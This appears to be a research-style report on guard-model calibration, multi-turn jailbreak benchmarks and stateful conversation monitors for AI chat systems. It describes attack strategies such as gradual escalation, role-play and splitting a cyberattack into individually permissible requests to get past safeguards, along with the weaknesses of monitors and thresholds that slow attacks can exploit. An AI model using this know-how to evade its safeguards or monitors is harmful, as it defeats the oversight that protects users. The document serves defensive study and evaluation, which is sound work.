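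An underconfident guard can still let attacks through. WildGuard usually labeled these prompts correctly, but often with a modest score. An operator who blocked only prompts scoring above 0.9, to avoid false refusals, could miss many attacks that WildGuard labels correctly at a threshold of 0.5.

Other guards were clearly overconfident on some of the prompts. The first two Llama Guard versions and the permissive Aegis Guard had ECEs above 50%, which underconfidence alone can't produce because confidence is never below 50%.

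#### Why the repairs did little

Liu and colleagues chose each guard's temperature using XSTest, which contains no jailbreaks, and those temperatures barely improved calibration on jailbreak prompts. Fitting the temperature to examples more like the prompts being scored can help more. On WildGuardMix, the XSTest temperature lowered the original Llama Guard's ECE from 28.6% to 26.0%, while a temperature fitted to 100 examples from the same source lowered it to 19.9%. But a defender has no labelled examples of attacks that nobody has tried yet. A single temperature also can't correct both overconfidence on ordinary prompts and underconfidence on attacks, because it moves every confidence in the same direction.

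Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. It gives the guard a blank message, records the probability of each label, and divides later probabilities by those values. WildGuard gave a blank message a 99.5% probability of being safe, so after the correction it labels a message unsafe whenever the original probability of "unsafe" exceeds about 0.5%. Such a low cut-off suits a collection full of attacks, but the correction raised WildGuard's average ECE on the general collections from 14.4% to 24.1%. With two labels, this method leaves the ranking of messages unchanged, so it mostly amounts to choosing a different threshold.

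Calibration can also depend on which model the guard is protecting. When Liu and colleagues tested the original Llama Guard on answers to jailbreak prompts, its ECE was 10.5% for answers by Llama 2 and 49.4% for answers by Solar. Chance probably explains some of the difference, because there were only 69 and 45 answers, spread over 15 bins. The difference is still a reason to retest a guard after replacing the model it protects.

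### Are newer guard models better calibrated?

Some are, though the best-calibrated guard isn't always the best at ranking. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, introduced LLaDA-Guard, which reverses the usual task. Most guards read a text and predict its label. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them on the assumption that the text is safe, and then on the assumption that it is unsafe. Its score is the difference:

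score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

A positive score means that "unsafe" explains the text better. Because every hidden word contributes to the score, the researchers expected the guard to depend less on a few alarming words and to be extremely confident less often.

They compared it with other guards on six collections of safe and unsafe examples. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a guard ranks unsafe examples above safe ones across all thresholds. The figures for expected calibration error (ECE) also include a seventh collection, which contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

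| Guard model | Ranking (AUPRC) | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 82.8 | 13.8% |
| WildGuard | 92.7 | 84.8 | 10.9% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 92.7 | 84.9 | 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 9.5% |

Of these four models, Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking the examples but had the worst calibration. Llama Guard 3 was better calibrated but was the worst at ranking them. Part of Qwen3Guard's calibration error may come from a difference in taxonomy, because the researchers ran it in strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe.

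These figures don't show how much guard models have improved since 2024. Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 14.5% on ToxicChat in tests by Liu and colleagues, but 7.7% in tests by Lek and colleagues. The two studies may have used different instructions, bins or ways of calculating confidence. An ECE is therefore most useful for comparing guards within one study.

#### Confident mistakes

Expected calibration error (ECE) is an average, so it can hide the most dangerous errors. If a guard labels 20 attacks among 1,000 messages safe with near certainty, those mistakes add at most 2 points to its ECE. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of detectors for prompt injection (instructions planted in text that an AI system reads), notes that a pooled ECE doesn't show where in the score range the errors lie.

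Lek and colleagues therefore also counted mistakes made with more than 90% confidence. LLaDA-Guard made relatively few, while Qwen3Guard made substantially more. A system that sends only low-confidence cases for closer checking will miss these mistakes.

Log loss is another way to detect confident mistakes. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the guard gave the correct label. A mistake made with 60% confidence has a log loss of 0.92, and one made with 99.9% confidence has a log loss of 6.9. Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's NemoGuard had almost the same average ECE, 12.7% and 12.6%, but their average log losses were 1.69 and 0.50. Llama Guard 4 must have made many more highly confident mistakes, which an operator comparing only the ECE figures would have missed.

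None of the seven collections consists of gradual multi-turn attacks, so LLaDA-Guard's advantage may not carry over to them.

#### Scores with no middle

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares ResponseGuard, a guard for text and images that gives a score without writing any reasoning, with GuardReasoner-VL, which reasons before giving a verdict. Their average F1 scores for detecting harmful answers were close, at 77.3 for ResponseGuard and 76.6 for GuardReasoner-VL.

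The scores behind those labels were very different. GuardReasoner-VL gave 99.8% of its verdicts a probability of almost exactly 0 or 1. When Na capped the false alarm rate (the share of harmless messages that a guard flags) at 1%, GuardReasoner-VL kept only about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful messages that it flags).

Suppose a guard gives the maximum score of 1 to most attacks and to 50 of 1,000 harmless messages. A threshold can either flag everything that scores 1, which gives a false alarm rate of 5%, or flag nothing, so no threshold gives a rate of 1%. Temperature scaling doesn't help because it can't separate equal scores.

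The guard's scores are probably close to 0 or 1 because it has usually written a conclusion by the time it chooses a label, which makes the label nearly certain. Averaging the verdicts from several samples of reasoning would still give 0 or 1 in most cases, since new reasoning changed only 2.5% of GuardReasoner-VL's verdicts on text.

This could matter for guards that reason about intent, although Na tested only one reasoning guard, and it did not reason about intent. IntentionReasoner has four labels, so its operator can at least choose among a few cut-offs.

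ResponseGuard's graded scores were more useful than the other guard's. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.3%, and temperature scaling with a single parameter lowered that to 1.5%. Handing off the half of cases where it was least confident reduced its error rate on the rest from 17.2% to 5.5%. Na developed ResponseGuard, and the two guards use different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't prove that reasoning caused the whole difference.

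### Why a threshold stops working

An operator who wants a 1% false alarm rate usually runs the guard on a sample of harmless messages and sets the threshold so that the guard flags 1% of them. With 1,000 messages, the threshold falls at the tenth-highest score. Even if later traffic is exactly like the sample, chance alone could put the true rate between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

Later traffic may also differ from the sample. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors that read a model's internal activity, warns that curated prompts can differ a lot from what people type into a chatbot. A threshold set on curated prompts may therefore give a very different false alarm rate in use. The study defines "calibration transfer" as a threshold's ability to keep its intended false alarm rate on new harmless traffic.

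*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) measured this kind of failure in text-similarity guardrails for AI agents. The researchers set thresholds that flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from each of two models, Luna and Sol. On legitimate replies to new kinds of request, the same thresholds flagged 15 of 192 from Luna (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from Sol (35.9%). Chance is a poor explanation for the increase, because if the replies were independent, a true rate above about 1.5% would be unlikely to produce 0 flags in 192. The request templates and the source formats both changed, so the test can't separate their effects.

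Raising the threshold also cut the number of failures the guardrail detected in Luna's replies from 11 of 19 to one. The operator would have given up most of the detections without getting the low false alarm rate in return.

Changes in the attacks can also lower detection without affecting the false alarm rate. Even the statistical guarantee of a conformal threshold depends on new cases resembling the calibration data, and *Conf-Guard* occasionally failed to meet its guarantee on attack strategies absent from that data.

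#### When the format changes

Some systems also set a confidence threshold, so that the guard decides the clear cases and sends the rest to a person or a stronger model. The share of cases the guard decides itself is its coverage. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such a threshold carries over to unfamiliar formats.

Researchers trained a small guard on 1,000 cases, each written in several formats, such as a single prompt, a conversation and a record of an agent's actions. They also gave one version of the guard calibration training, which penalised it when its confidence in one format differed from the average probability it gave the correct label in the case's other formats. The penalty was larger for overconfidence.

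The researchers set each version's threshold to give at least 80% coverage on familiar data, then tried that threshold on three new benchmarks. Two of these cover agents' actions, and the third covers whether an interaction complies with a given policy.

| | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage without calibration training | 34% | 42% | 41% |
| Coverage with calibration training | 73% | 78% | 76% |
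| F1 on decided cases, without calibration training | 87.5 | 79.9 | 85.4 |
| F1 on decided cases, with calibration training | 75.0 | 67.2 | 82.3 |

Without calibration training, the guard decided less than half as many cases as planned on ATBench and about half as many on the others. An operator who expected to review 2,000 of 10,000 cases would have received about 5,800 to 6,600. The guard did better on the cases it kept, but it kept far fewer. This threshold was too cautious, but if reviewers can't handle the extra work, the operator will be under pressure to lower it, which would let the guard decide more doubtful cases alone.

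Across all cases, the two versions had almost the same F1 scores, so ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem. Temperature scaling was again less effective than calibration training. With a temperature fitted to familiar data, its average ECE on the new benchmarks was 18.5%, compared with 7.9%.

#### When the model changes

A threshold can also become miscalibrated when the traffic stays the same. Some guardrails use a probe, a simple classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, and updating the model changes that activity. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model without changing the probes or their thresholds.

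Across 18 comparisons covering 16 updates to public models, the false alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. Eight of the ten increases came from a first group of nine comparisons, in which most updates turned a basic text-predicting model into one that follows instructions. The other two came from a second group of nine, in which nearly all the updates were to models that already followed instructions. The groups also used different data and input formats, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

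In the worst case, an update to Mistral-7B raised the probe's false alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, while its AUROC, the chance that it scores a harmful prompt above a harmless one, fell by only 0.0058. Another update instead cut the probe's detection of harmful prompts from 73.8% to 36.5%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator who monitored only the AUROC would have missed both changes.

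For example, if the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a 1% false alarm rate puts the threshold about 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the ranking stays the same, but about 9% of harmless prompts exceed the threshold. In most of the comparisons, changes in the average and spread of harmless scores accounted well for the change in false alarms.

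The threshold is fairly easy to repair. Shire and Kim reset it by running their stored harmless prompts through each updated model in the first group, which needed no new labels and returned the average false alarm rate to within 2% of its target. However, resetting the threshold can't improve how the probe ranks prompts. After the worst update, detection of harmful prompts rose from 39.6% to 79.1%, but only because the probe was flagging far more prompts of all kinds. With the false alarm rate back at 1%, detection was 35.1%.

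### False alarms over a long conversation

Checking every turn creates more chances for a false alarm. The table extends the earlier calculation, which assumed independent errors, to other false alarm rates and conversation lengths. Each cell gives the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation.

| False alarm rate per turn | 5 turns | 20 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
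| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 0.05% | 0.2% | 1% | 2% |

To interrupt only 1% of harmless twenty-turn conversations, a guard would need a false alarm rate of about one in 2,000 turns.

Real errors are correlated. A virologist who triggers one false alarm is likely to trigger another, so false alarms interrupt fewer conversations than the table suggests. In the extreme case, if 1% of conversations triggered an alarm on every turn and the rest never did, only 1% would be interrupted, but the people in those conversations would be unable to use the system for their work at all.

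Na's tests of ResponseGuard show a similar effect within a single answer. When the guard checked an answer after every sentence, it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 3.3% per sentence would be enough to interrupt 28.5% of harmless ten-sentence answers.

Operators can reduce these interruptions by raising the score at which the guard blocks. How many more attacks the guard then misses depends on how well it ranks messages and how many turns of an attack look suspicious. Suppose the scores of harmless and suspicious turns follow bell curves with the same spread, and the average for suspicious turns is two standard deviations higher. The AUROC is then 0.92, about the same as for several of the probes that Shire and Kim tested.

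| False alarms per turn | Harmless 20-turn conversations interrupted | Attacks detected if one turn looks suspicious | Attacks detected if five turns look suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 37% | 90% |
| 0.05% | 1% | 10% | 40% |

Repeated checks also help the defender, since the guard has five chances to catch an attack with five suspicious turns. A gradual attack is designed to reduce those chances. If only its last turn looks suspicious, the guard has one chance to catch it, using a threshold that the operator loosened to avoid flagging the many harmless turns in other conversations.

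A monitor could combine the evidence from every turn instead of judging each turn separately, but calibration errors would then compound. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and each of ten turns is independently 1.5 times as likely to appear in an attack as in a harmless conversation. The correct probability of an attack is about 5.5%. If an overconfident guard treats each turn as 2.25 times as likely, it calculates 77%. The guard could therefore end a harmless conversation because of an error that would hardly matter on a single turn. An underconfident guard could miss a real attack by underestimating the evidence at each turn.

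Another way to interrupt fewer harmless conversations is to let an alarm trigger a closer check instead of a refusal, as OpenAI does with its fast classifiers and slower safety reasoner. If the first check wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns and the second wrongly confirms 5% of those, 0.05% of harmless turns are interrupted, which affects about 1% of harmless twenty-turn conversations. The 5% error rate may be hard to achieve, because the harmless messages that reach the second check are the ones that most resemble attacks.

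## How often do multi-turn attacks succeed against current models?

In May 2026, Cisco published a comparison of 15 proprietary models in which multi-turn attacks succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time, depending on the model. Cisco tested the models without separate guardrails. Outside testers who attacked a newer model with its guardrails on had far less success, but their tests mostly concerned cybersecurity. The results are hard to compare because testers define success differently.

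### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

Widely used safety benchmarks such as HarmBench send a model one prompt and judge one answer. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested whether scores from single-prompt tests predict how a model behaves when the attacker can continue the conversation. Both work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so benefits if buyers think models need extra protection. In its summary of the study, Cisco argues that defence has to move outside the model and names its own product, AI Defense.

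Each of the 15 models received the same 2,006 single-turn prompts. The 15 models together also received 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the model's answers. The table gives the attack success rates for nine of the models.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
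| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The other six, four Claude models and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, had multi-turn rates between 12.18% and 16.20%.

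Single-turn scores predicted multi-turn scores poorly. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 resisted single prompts almost equally well, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed on about a third of the single prompts but had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all the models.

Turning on reasoning cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok by about half, from 88.30% to 43.47%, in otherwise identical tests. Reasoning may help the model work out what the user wants, as deliberative alignment is meant to do, but Conley and Chang did not test the cause, and Grok was the only model they tested with and without reasoning. Users of an app built on Grok may not know whether its developer turned reasoning on.

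Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks. For success rates between 8% and 16%, the margin of error is roughly 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points. The true margins are wider because several attacks came from the same conversation and were not independent. The order of the eight models with the lowest rates is therefore uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between them and Gemini 3 Pro.

#### What the attacks contained

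Conley and Chang sorted the multi-turn attacks into five strategies. Across all models, success rates ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. Another strategy is to rephrase requests that the model has refused, so the overall rates cover repeated attempts as well as gradual conversations. Success rates varied far more between models than between strategies. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart.

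The study also counted every successful multi-turn attack equally, though some sought a model's hidden instructions and others concerned murder. Attacks concerning murder succeeded in 61.33% of 75 cases, and those concerning bomb threats in 3.70% of 54. Most categories had only about five attacks per model, too few to show which model is safest on a given subject.

Cisco's researchers also chose many of the prompts because they were difficult, so the rates don't estimate how often attackers succeed in ordinary use.

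#### Do the differences measure the effect of extra turns?

The differences between the single-turn and multi-turn results only partly reflect the effect of extra turns, because the two tests used different attacks. The Nova models did 26 to 35 points better in the multi-turn test, but extra turns probably didn't make them safer. More likely, the single-turn collection contained many prompts that Nova handles badly. A similar mismatch could explain some of the increases in attack success on other models. Li and colleagues kept the harmful requests the same, so their experiments are better evidence about the effect of the turns themselves.

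Conley and Chang recommend a manual review of any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points. That rule would flag Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate, but would pass a model that failed 60% of the time in both tests. A buyer worried about persistent attackers would learn more from the multi-turn rate than from the difference between the two rates.

Cisco also suggests that the gap tends to be narrower for companies that emphasise safety in public. However, the study covers only five companies, and results vary a lot between models from the same company. For example, the multi-turn rate for OpenAI's models was 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and 12.18% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

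### What developers report about newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since Cisco's study. Much of the public evidence about these models comes from system cards, documents in which developers describe a model's capabilities and safety tests.

OpenAI reports multi-turn jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra separately from tests with fixed prompts. It ran multi-turn tests again for the October update described in its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The Astra card also includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, but these cover the model's alignment and how well people can monitor its reasoning, not its resistance to jailbreaks.

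For its multi-turn tests, Anthropic has experts describe a user, including the user's aims and tactics, and another model then plays that user. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 played the users. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Each area of risk has its own grading rules, so Anthropic warns against comparing scores between areas.

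Overall, the new model did about as well in these conversations as its predecessor, Mythos 5. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported better results than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons but worse results on surveillance and influence operations. A newer model can therefore resist gradual attacks better on one subject and worse on another, and a single average would not show this.

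The influence operations test resembles the attacks that intent-aware guardrails are meant to catch. It runs ten conversations for each of 16 scenarios, and in each conversation the user gradually reveals a deceptive purpose. Many of the requests look like ordinary work, such as editing text or organising data. Partial help counts as a failure, even if the model stops before completing the task. Anthropic introduced this test with Fable 5.1 to replace an earlier one, so scores from before and after the change aren't comparable.

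A simulated user is cheap and consistent, but it may be a weaker attacker than a determined person. Opus 4.6 is also older than the models it was testing. The experiments with adaptive planning showed that a better attacker can succeed much more often in the same number of turns.

#### The effect of a system prompt

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, as a developer might use it, and with one nearly identical to that of its public chatbot, claude.ai. The table gives results for single-turn requests in seven languages.

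| Claude Fable 5.1 | No system prompt | claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a harmful answer | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |

The instructions reduced harmful answers by a factor of about 11 but also led to a few more refusals. The test used plain harmful requests, not necessarily jailbreaks, but Anthropic says the system prompt also helped in multi-turn conversations. Anthropic had found the same with Claude Opus 5. Cisco tested models without a system prompt, so its attack success rates probably overstate how vulnerable a well-configured chatbot is, even one without a guard model.

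The 5.33% also depends on strict grading, and a more lenient judge would have reported a lower rate. On drug questions, Fable 5.1 often refused the explicit request and then gave practical details meant to reduce harm. Anthropic counted many of these answers as failures, even when they discouraged drug use.

### Tests with the guardrails switched on

Separate guardrails can lower these rates further. If a guard model stopped 80% of the multi-turn attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.4 in Cisco's test, the success rate would fall from 24.68% to about 4.9%. The real benefit could be smaller, because a conversation that misleads the main model about the user's purpose may mislead the guard model too. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang said that guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it".

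Jailbreak rates depend on which version of a model the testers used. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a newer pair that again share one underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. A cybersecurity or biology jailbreak rate measured on one wouldn't apply to the other.

Anthropic published the results of outside tests of the earlier Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on. Gray Swan, an AI security company, used an automated attacker to ask for information on 100 harmful subjects and 100 dual-use ones. It obtained useful information on none of the harmful subjects and two of the dual-use ones. That is a very good result, though no successes on 100 harmful subjects is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Another company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could weaponize for a cyberattack.

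#### Eleven reported breaks

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working attacks on publicly known software flaws. Its testers got no complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but they reported 11 possible breaks, which Anthropic then reviewed.

One of the 11 consisted of finding and fixing a flaw, which Anthropic's rules allow. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that were each permissible, without showing Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. Six of these produced no working attack. The other four did, but only because a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps.

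The number of successes is therefore 11 if one counts reported breaks, 10 for divided tasks, 4 for working attacks, and 0 for working attacks that Fable 5.1 produced on its own.

The safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim but allowed the divided requests, because the aim lay outside what the safeguards could observe. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced similar results without Fable 5.1's help, though it reports no measurement of this. If it is right, these four cases did little to increase the danger.

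These tests cover cybersecurity, where Anthropic deliberately made Fable's safeguards cautious, so the results may not apply to subjects with lighter protection. Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs and published the results for its own product, so it has an interest in a low rate, just as Cisco has an interest in a high one.

#### Blocking one known technique

A very high blocking rate may apply to only one kind of attack. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier handles techniques its developers haven't seen. Even with the known technique, an attacker who keeps trying may eventually get through.

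### How a judge decides that an attack succeeded

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means only that it scored better on tests that somebody built. Every such test includes a rule for judging answers. In the made-up example below, testers judge 100 conversations, all with the same kind of harmful goal, by two rules. The lenient rule counts an attack as successful if the model's last answer is not a refusal. The strict rule counts it as successful if the conversation as a whole gives usable help towards the original goal.

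| Label of the conversation | Number | Success under the lenient rule? | Success under the strict rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals throughout | 40 | No | No |
| Only general information | 20 | Yes | No |
| Drifted to a harmless subject | 15 | Yes | No |
| On the subject, but wrong or unusable | 10 | Yes | No |
| Usable help in the last answer | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Usable help in earlier answers, then a refusal | 5 | No | Yes |
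| **Attack success rate** | | **55%** | **15%** |

The lenient rule gives a success rate nearly four times as high as the stricter one, but it misses five of the 15 conversations that did real harm. A stricter definition of harm can therefore count successes that a simpler rule misses, if it covers the whole conversation.

Drift is a particular problem in multi-turn tests because an attacker that keeps softening its request to avoid refusals may end up asking for something harmless. A judge that doesn't know the original goal may then count the answer as a successful attack.

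Usefulness is harder to judge, because a confident and detailed answer can still be wrong. A language model acting as judge may lack the chemistry or biology knowledge to spot the errors, and testers can't safely try out the instructions. The low harm scores in the study by Zhuang and colleagues suggest that a high success rate doesn't necessarily mean much dangerous help.

In one of Anthropic's internal tests for cyberattacks, an automated attacker tries to make a model carry out tasks inside a closed-off computer environment. A program checks whether the attack achieved its goal, so a plausible but faulty answer counts as a failed attack. Fable 5.1 was about as robust in this test as Fable 5. No similar check exists for most other harms, such as encouraging self-harm or helping a stalker.

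Anthropic rates the severity of jailbreaks as well as counting successes, which matters because a low success rate can still include one very serious failure. The rating considers how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort a real attack would take, and how easily other people could find the technique. Anthropic has found no jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, though there could still be many smaller failures.

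#### Mistakes by the judge

Even a good rule gives a misleading rate if the judge applies it badly. The measured rate depends on two properties of the judge:

measured rate = t × p + f × (1 − p)

Here p is the true attack success rate, t is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes.

Suppose a judge counts 90% of successful attacks as successes, but also 5% of failed ones. If half the attacks really succeed, the measured rate is 47.5%, close to the true rate. If only 1% succeed, the measured rate is 5.85%, and about 85% of the counted successes are really failures. A judge that is adequate for testing a weak model can therefore be nearly useless for testing a strong one. As models improve, testers need to check more of the counted successes by hand.

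Conley and Chang took their success labels from Cisco's testing system without judging the answers again, and give no error rates for them. If the judge had the error rates in this example, Nova 2 Lite's true rate would be about 3.4% rather than 7.89%. Grok's 88.30% would still mean that nearly every attack succeeded.

### What the rate is a share of

Two testers could agree about every answer and still report different rates, because they count different things.

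| Test | What counts as one case | When the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Conley and Chang, multi-turn | One attack within a conversation | The attack achieves its aim |
| Anthropic, multi-turn | One conversation | The model behaves inappropriately at any point |
| OpenAI, multi-turn | A set of attempts | Any attempt obtains unsafe help |
| Gray Swan, information requests | One subject | The attacker obtains useful information |

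In the made-up example, 15 of the 100 conversations gave usable help, a success rate of 15% per conversation. If the 100 conversations were five attempts at each of 20 harmful goals, those 15 successes could cover as few as three goals (15%) or as many as 15 (75%).

The same uncertainty affects Cisco's figures. Its conversations contained about 4.8 attacks on average. If all of Nova 2 Lite's conversations were that length, its success rate of 7.89% per attack could mean that anywhere from about 8% to 38% of them included at least one success. The share would be about 8% if the successes were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, and about 38% if no conversation had more than one.

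## Can a monitor that follows the whole conversation detect the attack?

The best monitors that follow the whole conversation stop most attacks that resemble their training data, but they also interrupt many harmless conversations and do much worse on unfamiliar attacks. Published scores can overstate their performance because the attacks and harmless conversations in a test often differ in ways unrelated to harm, such as length.

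A monitor can take earlier turns into account by adding up a risk score, using a neural network that learns what to remember, or checking whether the next answer would complete something harmful.

### Adding up risk over the turns

The simplest stateful monitor scores each turn and keeps a running total in which older turns count for less:

Rₜ = d × Rₜ₋₁ + sₜ

Here sₜ is the score of the current turn, Rₜ₋₁ is the total after the previous turn, and d is the share of that total the monitor keeps.

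In the made-up example below, d is 0.8 and the monitor intervenes when the total reaches 1.0. The attack becomes steadily more suspicious. The harmless user is an addiction counsellor, whose questions about drugs all get moderate scores.

| Turn | Attack: turn score | Attack: running total | Counsellor: turn score | Counsellor: running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
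| 2 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.3 | **1.02** |
| 5 | 0.5 | **1.16** | 0.3 | 1.11 |

The monitor catches the attack on the fifth turn, because 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.5 is 1.16. A guardrail that judged each turn alone with a threshold of 0.6 would have missed it. But the monitor also interrupts the counsellor, one turn earlier. A threshold of 1.13 would separate the two conversations at this point, but one more question scoring 0.3 would raise the counsellor's total to 1.19. If every turn scores s, the total approaches s / (1 − d), so with these settings any conversation that keeps scoring above 0.2 will eventually trigger the monitor.

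Faster decay helps in this example. With d at 0.5, the attack peaks at 0.81 and the counsellor's conversation at 0.65, so a threshold of 0.7 separates them. But the monitor can then miss slow attacks, because earlier scores fade between suspicious turns. If a turn scoring zero came between each suspicious turn and the next, the attack would peak at 0.62, below the threshold.

A running total also adds little when single turns already look suspicious. *HRGuard* (2026), a monitor for relationship manipulation in conversations with AI agents, has one threshold for single turns and another for the accumulated score. In its tests, using either threshold alone gave almost the same results as using both, because the attackers' individual turns scored well above the thresholds.

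#### Three signals instead of one

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik use the term Conversational Risk Accumulation, in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, for conversations that are harmful as a whole although every turn scores below the threshold. Their framework calculates three signals after each turn:

- **Drift** measures how far the conversation has moved from the user's opening request.
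- **Accumulation** measures how much sensitive information the model has disclosed about each person, organisation or place. A nearly complete profile counts for far more than a single detail.
- **Compliance** measures whether the model's refusals have become rarer over recent turns.

The framework scales each signal to a range of 0 to 1 and combines them with fixed weights:

risk = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × accumulation + 0.20 × compliance

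For example, signals of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 give a risk of 0.485, just above the suggested warning level of 0.45. This sum has no decay, and the signals already reflect the conversation's history, although the researchers suggest gradually giving old disclosures less weight in very long sessions.

The test set for the sum had 240 conversations of eight turns each, half of them attacks and half harmless conversations on matching topics. The sum's AUROC was 0.598, little better than guessing. At a threshold chosen to catch 90% of attacks, it flagged two-thirds of the harmless conversations.

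The sum worked almost perfectly on two of the three kinds of attack. On the third, in which a user gradually collects details about a person, its AUROC was 0.159, far worse than guessing. The harmless versions asked about famous people such as Marie Curie, and the software found more names and places in those answers than in answers about the invented targets. The accumulation signal was measuring how much information the model gave about people, whether or not that information was dangerous.

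Drift can mislead in the same way, because ordinary users change the subject too. When Mishra and colleagues compared three-turn attacks with three-turn conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats, the sum had an AUROC of 0.083, meaning it usually rated the ordinary conversations as riskier than the attacks.

The researchers therefore recommend the fixed sum only for explaining alerts. For detection, they trained CRA-Net, a small neural network that takes the three signals and a few other features of each turn. Its AUROC on the same 240 conversations was 0.993, though much of that success came from how they built the test.

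### Learning what to remember

*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) replaced the hand-made signals with a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the conversation from one turn to the next. The researchers work for Highflame, a security vendor, and tested their own product.

DeepContext handles each user message in three steps. First, an encoder turns the message into a list of 1,024 numbers, giving more weight to words associated with known attacks. Next, the network uses these numbers to update its hidden state, a list of 2,048 numbers that summarises the earlier turns. Finally, a classifier estimates the probability of harm from the updated state and the current message. Because the classifier also gets the message directly, it can flag an openly harmful request that follows a harmless conversation.

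The network updates each number in the hidden state as follows:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) × hₜ₋₁ + zₜ × cₜ

Here hₜ₋₁ is the old value, cₜ is a proposed new value based on the message and the old state, and zₜ is a number between 0 and 1. If zₜ is 0.1, the network keeps 90% of the old value. The operator fixes the running total's rate of forgetting in advance, whereas this network learns to set the rate separately for each message and each part of the state. In principle, it can therefore retain a suspicious detail through many turns of small talk.

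Albrethsen and colleagues trained DeepContext on about 437,000 conversations, a fifth of them malicious, and tested it on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations.

| Guardrail | F1 | Recall | Precision | Average turn of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 4.2 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 5.8 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 5.0 |
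| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 3.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 6.1 |

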